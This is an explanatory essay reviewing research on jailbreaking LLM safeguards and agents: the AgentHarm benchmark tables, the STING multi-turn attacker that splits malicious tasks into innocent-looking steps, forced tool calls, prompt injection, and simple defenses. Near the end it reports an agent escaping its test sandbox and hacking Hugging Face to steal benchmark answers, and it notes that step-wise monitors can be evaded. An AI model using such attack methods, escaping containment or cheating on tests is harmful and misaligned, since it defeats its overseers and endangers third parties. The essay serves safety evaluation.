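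By Andriushchenko's standard, the two zeros are still results from a static test. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks mainly because of the cost, and they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by their random method, if one exists. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of all possible attacks that would work is probably below 0.3%. But the components allow more than 100 million combinations, so there could still be up to 300,000 working ones, and an attacker who learns from failures would not have to search for them at random.

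Even so, this is much better evidence than R2D2's 12%. R2D2's tester used one method, whereas FAR.AI used a wide range of attacks that broke two other leading systems hundreds of times. FAR.AI's result shows that the best safeguards of mid-2026 resisted low-effort recombinations of public jailbreaks, the kind of attack most people could manage.

The judging errors mostly make the safeguards look better than they were. In a check against human labels on 600 answers, the automated judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of other answers. The table would also omit an attack that worked on half the requests, even though it would be useful to a criminal. However, the safeguards may look worse than they were because Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They cite evidence that jailbroken frontier models keep their capabilities, but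 a capable model could still give deliberately faulty answers of the kind that Panfilov and colleagues describe.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Users worldwide regained access on July 1, after the jailbreak was addressed, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. The company could repair it quickly, an advantage over open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but someone had found a serious vulnerability within days of the model's release.

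### The price of a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used attackers closer to the kind Andriushchenko asks for. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak on a particular system and record how long it takes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, the later system took about 40 times as much expert effort to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. These figures cover each system's safeguards as a whole and measure the attacker's effort in expert working time.

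UK AISI still broke every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So Andriushchenko's claim that adaptive attackers get through also holds for systems much newer than the models he tested in 2024. His description of those models as "completely non-robust" fits the newer systems less well, because a yes-or-no standard doesn't distinguish a system that can be broken in 10 minutes from one that takes an expert all day to break.

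The extra hours an attack takes would stop most casual users and give a company more suspicious activity to notice before the attack succeeds. But a well-funded group can easily pay for a day of expert work, and it can reuse a universal jailbreak until the company finds and blocks it. An attacker can also switch to a weaker system.

The improvement seems to come from deliberate work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Davies found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance across the models the institute tested. The protection is also narrow. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

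Strong protection in every domain could make models less useful to ordinary users. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. These are exam questions, so most of the refusals were presumably unnecessary. Passing refused questions to a second model recovers most of the lost usefulness, but that model then needs safeguards strong enough for those questions.

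## Does chatbot safety carry over to agents?

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a browser or email. It can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer does damage only if someone acts on it. Suppose the publisher of detective novels lets its chatbot send email, and a reader asks it to send the murderer's name to every subscriber. If the agent complies, it gives away the ending before anyone at the publisher has seen the email.

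A late refusal can prevent more harm with an agent than with a chatbot. Once a chatbot has revealed a name it should have withheld, an apology in the next sentence makes no difference. An agent that drafts a harmful email but declines to send it prevents all of the harm, and one that stops halfway through a mailing list prevents half. In principle, this could make agents safer than chatbots, because they have more chances to stop.

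### How AgentHarm works

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this kind of misuse, built with UK AISI. It has 110 malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task has four versions, which differ in how much detail they give and whether they name the first tool to use. The tools are simulated, so the search tool returns prepared pages and the email tool sends nothing.

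In one task, the agent has to find a forger and order a fake passport. The grading code checks whether the agent used all the necessary tools, used them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model then judges only whether the email really orders the passport. If task $i$ has $m_i$ checks and the agent satisfies $c_i$ of them, its harm score over $N$ tasks is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

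An agent that emailed the wrong address but did everything else correctly would score 75% on the passport task. This method depends much less on a judge's overall impression than the chatbot tests do, and a vague answer gets few points.

Every task has a harmless counterpart, in this case reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse. The researchers left 30% of the tasks unpublished so they could later check whether a model had already seen the test.

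The table gives results for seven of the 15 models, in percent. The jailbreak is a prompt template from Andriushchenko's chatbot research. The team adapted it slightly for tool use, tuned it mainly on one task, and then used it once per request on every model.

| Model | Harm score, no attack | Refusals, no attack | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
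| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2 | 1.1 | 80.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 22.0 | 68.8 | 2.3 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 13.6 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7 | 78.4 | 56.1 | 3.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5 | 85.2 | 68.7 | 16.7 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1 | 83.7 | 6.6 | 90.5 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 4.3 | 91.2 | 4.3 | 92.0 | 38.6 |

GPT-4o and the Mistral model complied with many harmful requests without any jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most direct requests, but the jailbreak removed most of that protection and left the model's abilities intact. On the requests it did not refuse after the jailbreak, it scored 81.9%, almost exactly its score on harmless tasks. This partly answers the objection that jailbroken models produce nothing useful, but the tasks are fairly easy. For example, the model can find a forger with one search of a simulated web, and finding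 a real one would take more work.

Llama-3.1 405B looks very safe, but it often failed to write tool calls in the required format and scored only 38.6% on the harmless tasks. The jailbreak template did not reduce its refusals, though it cut the refusal rate of the smaller Llama-3.1 8B from 93.9% to 33.3%. Nobody tailored an attack to the larger model. R2D2 also did well against the standard attack, but not when Andriushchenko tried a different prompt format.

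The results also show that an agent can do part of a harmful task before refusing. Many providers let a customer force the model to call a tool, and the team tried this as a second, simpler attack. Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate barely changed, from 85.2% to 84.5%, but its harm score doubled from 14.4% to 29.5%. The runs without a refusal had an average harm score of 84.0%, so they contributed about $0.155 \times 84.0 \approx 13$ points. The other 16 or so must have come from runs in which the agent did part of the task and then refused. Some of those steps may have been as harmless as a web search, but the refusal rate alone does not reflect any of them.

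### The same request in chat and as a task

A model with a high harm score might also have helped with the same requests in chat, so the score alone does not show that safety training transfers badly to agents. To compare the two settings, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote many of the tasks as similar requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of four models refused.

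| Model | Chat, no attack | Agent, no attack | Chat, jailbreak | Agent, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 50.0 | 31.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6 | 81.8 | 72.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2 | 86.4 | 100 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5 | 88.6 | 72.7 | 29.5 |

Without an attack, all four models refused less often as agents than as chatbots. The gap is large for GPT-4o and small for the Claude models. The paper reports a comparison of 76 tasks, excluding self-harm, terrorism and violence, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, so each rate is probably based on 44 requests. If so, each Claude model refused three fewer requests as an agent, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o refused ten fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance.

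The gaps under attack are wider but harder to interpret. The team had tuned the template on an agent task, so it may have been less effective in chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72.7% refusal rate in chat doesn't mean it was robust there, since attacks tailored to chat broke it every time. Claude 3 Haiku, by contrast, refused more under attack as an agent than in chat, and more than it did with no attack. It may have recognized the template as suspicious.

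The agents' default instructions may also have lowered refusal rates. The agents were told to call all the necessary tools, ask no follow-up questions and fulfill the request as accurately as possible. Such instructions are normal for an agent, so the lower refusal rates are realistic, but they may reflect pressure to finish the job as well as a gap in what the model learned. The paper suggests that refusal training may have focused on chat and "sometimes struggles to transfer", which fits the idea that tool use is out-of-distribution for a model trained to refuse in conversation. Most of the Claude models' refusals did transfer, however.

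Results from xAI, the developer of Grok, are more recent but less direct. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version complied with 14% of AgentHarm requests and 7% of harmful chat requests, while the version without reasoning complied with 4% and 5%. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the chat figure is down to 0% but the AgentHarm figure is up to 30%, again with no jailbreak. xAI seems to have fixed the model's safety in chat while neglecting its safety in agent tasks.

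However, the chat requests come from xAI's own collection, so the two sets may differ in difficulty, and xAI may have graded the two models differently. The same system card also includes an automated audit in which another AI system invents scenarios to test whether Grok cooperates with misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 14% of the chat scenarios and 18% of the agent scenarios. The two earlier models cooperated less often as agents, with rates falling from 33% in chat to 24% for Grok 4.1 and from 19% to 16% for Grok 4. Chatbot safety may therefore carry over poorly to agents in any given model, but it doesn't do so in every model.

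Agents also face prompt injection from the emails and web pages they read. Refusal training is a poor fit for this problem, because whether an agent should forward a file can depend on who gave the instruction. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 follows its standing instructions better than earlier models, which also made it more vulnerable when those instructions encouraged misuse. A similar tendency to obey could explain the prompt injection result, although xAI doesn't draw that connection.

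### An attacker who keeps talking

In AgentHarm, the attacker sends a single message. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026), which Andriushchenko co-wrote, replaces that attacker with STING, a system that simulates a user who adapts to the agent's responses. One language model generates a harmless-looking persona and divides the malicious task into steps. A second plays the persona and asks the agent for each step in turn. Two others check whether the agent refused and whether it completed the step, and the attacker then rephrases the request or moves on. STING tries up to ten such strategies per task, with up to ten turns each.

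The table gives harm scores in percent for English requests.

| Model | Single request | STING, up to 5 strategies | STING, up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

In the single-request column, GPT-5.1 scored half of what GPT-4o had in 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later study adapted the tools and the grading, so small differences mean little. Still, direct requests to agents clearly remained a problem in late 2025, when these models were new.

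The increase under STING is harder to interpret because each task's recorded score is the best from all the strategies tried. Keeping the best result raises the score even if no strategy is better than a direct request, as with repeated attempts on a chatbot.

AgentHarm gives some idea of how much repetition can raise harm scores. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the same jailbreak five times and kept the best result, GPT-4o's score rose from 70.7% to 83.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65.1% to 79.7%. Under STING, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose by a similar amount, 16 points, and GPT-5.1's by 10, so repetition could plausibly explain much of both gains. It is much less likely to explain the gains of more than 30 points for Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2.

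Extra attempts don't help every attack, either. Talokar and colleagues also gave five strategies per task to X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, and its best results were only 2.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 27.0% on Qwen3-Next, both lower than for a single direct request. The way STING breaks up a task therefore seems to matter, and a comparison with ten repeated or reworded single requests would show how much. For a company worried about misuse, the best of ten is still the relevant number, since a real attacker can also try ten times.

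The study's results on language are consistent with Andriushchenko's earlier observation that refusals carry over well between languages. Talokar and colleagues ran STING in six languages besides English and estimated how likely each new strategy was to succeed after the previous ones had failed. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference between languages. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in Urdu than in English. Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Telugu, mainly because its clumsy tool use there produced results that didn't serve the attacker's purpose. The models did about equally well on harmless tasks in every language, so a general loss of ability can't explain why the less widely used languages gave attackers no consistent advantage.

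### A cheap defense

Talokar and colleagues also tested three simple defenses on Qwen3-Next, allowing STING five strategies. Adding a short safety prompt to the agent's standing instructions reduced harm scores by an average of 37.3% across the seven languages, but it also reduced performance on harmless tasks by 5.8%. OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to both the attacker's messages and the agent's replies, reduced harm scores by 10.0%. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, reduced them by 3.8% in English and by less in the other languages. Both filters check for suspicious text, but STING is designed to make each message look innocent.

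A safety prompt of a few sentences is worth adding, but these reductions are relative. In English the prompt cut the score by 38.9%, which would bring Qwen3-Next from 67.8% to about 41%. That is still higher than its score on direct requests with no defense.

AgentHarm had already shown that the effect of such a prompt depends heavily on the model. A similar instruction cut the jailbroken GPT-4o's harm score from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7% to 29.4%, but Mistral Large 2's fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%. The researchers tuned their jailbreak without the instruction in place, and they note that further work might produce one that gets around it. By Andriushchenko's standard, the good results are promising but preliminary.

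### What Andriushchenko asks for

In his 2025 slides, Andriushchenko names robust guardrails as a key challenge and says that autonomous agents need "new algorithmic solutions for safety and monitoring". He lists pre-release testing with companies and government institutes among his own methods. He also sees a special role for academic researchers, who can provide an independent picture and work on longer-term problems. These are mostly research aims, and he doesn't turn them into standards that a company could meet or fail.

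Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have used benchmarks he co-wrote, according to his Foresight Institute profile. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company chose AgentHarm because models that can execute real function calls pose added risk. But a company that runs its own tests also decides which ones to report. The detailed contents of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) list tests of jailbreaks and general refusals but not AgentHarm, even though xAI presents the model as its best yet at long autonomous tasks. If outside testers ran the same test on each new version, they could show whether the 30% for Grok 4.20 was a lapse or part of a trend.

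An accident in July 2026 gave a reason to monitor agents. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The agent escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the benchmark's hidden answers. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Andriushchenko gave a statement on the incident on July 23, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Maksym Andriushchenko, Ph.D*.

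The escape is poor evidence that refusal training fails, because the safeguards had been deliberately lowered. Nobody had asked the agent to attack Hugging Face, either, so this was a different problem from misuse by a malicious user. The escape is better evidence about containment and oversight. The agent took thousands of actions, and OpenAI said in a separate post that it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. Stephen Casper, a researcher at Harvard, told Scientific American that such monitoring should have been standard already. STING exploits the same weakness in step-by-step monitoring through a user's requests, each of which can look harmless even though the sequence is harmful.

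OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two external partners had also seen models act beyond the intended limits of a test. Testers sometimes have to lower safeguards to learn what a model can do, so more testing of strong agents will require better-isolated test environments. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior.

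These measures do little to make open-weight models safe. An attacker who runs a model on their own computers can delete the safety prompt, skip the monitoring and fine-tune away the refusals. Andriushchenko has asked whether open-weight models can be made safe at all, but he hasn't answered the question. It is more pressing for agents, because they can carry out tasks for an attacker as well as provide information.

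His work is moving toward more autonomous systems. The topics listed for prospective students on his MATS page include the risks of automated AI research, bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), automating safety research, and measuring what agents can do on long tasks. AgentHarm's tasks need between two and eight tools and take a few minutes. An agent that does research for days would have far more opportunities to go wrong, and there might be no malicious request for it to refuse. That may be why he also lists new alignment methods, which would have to shape what an agent does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.
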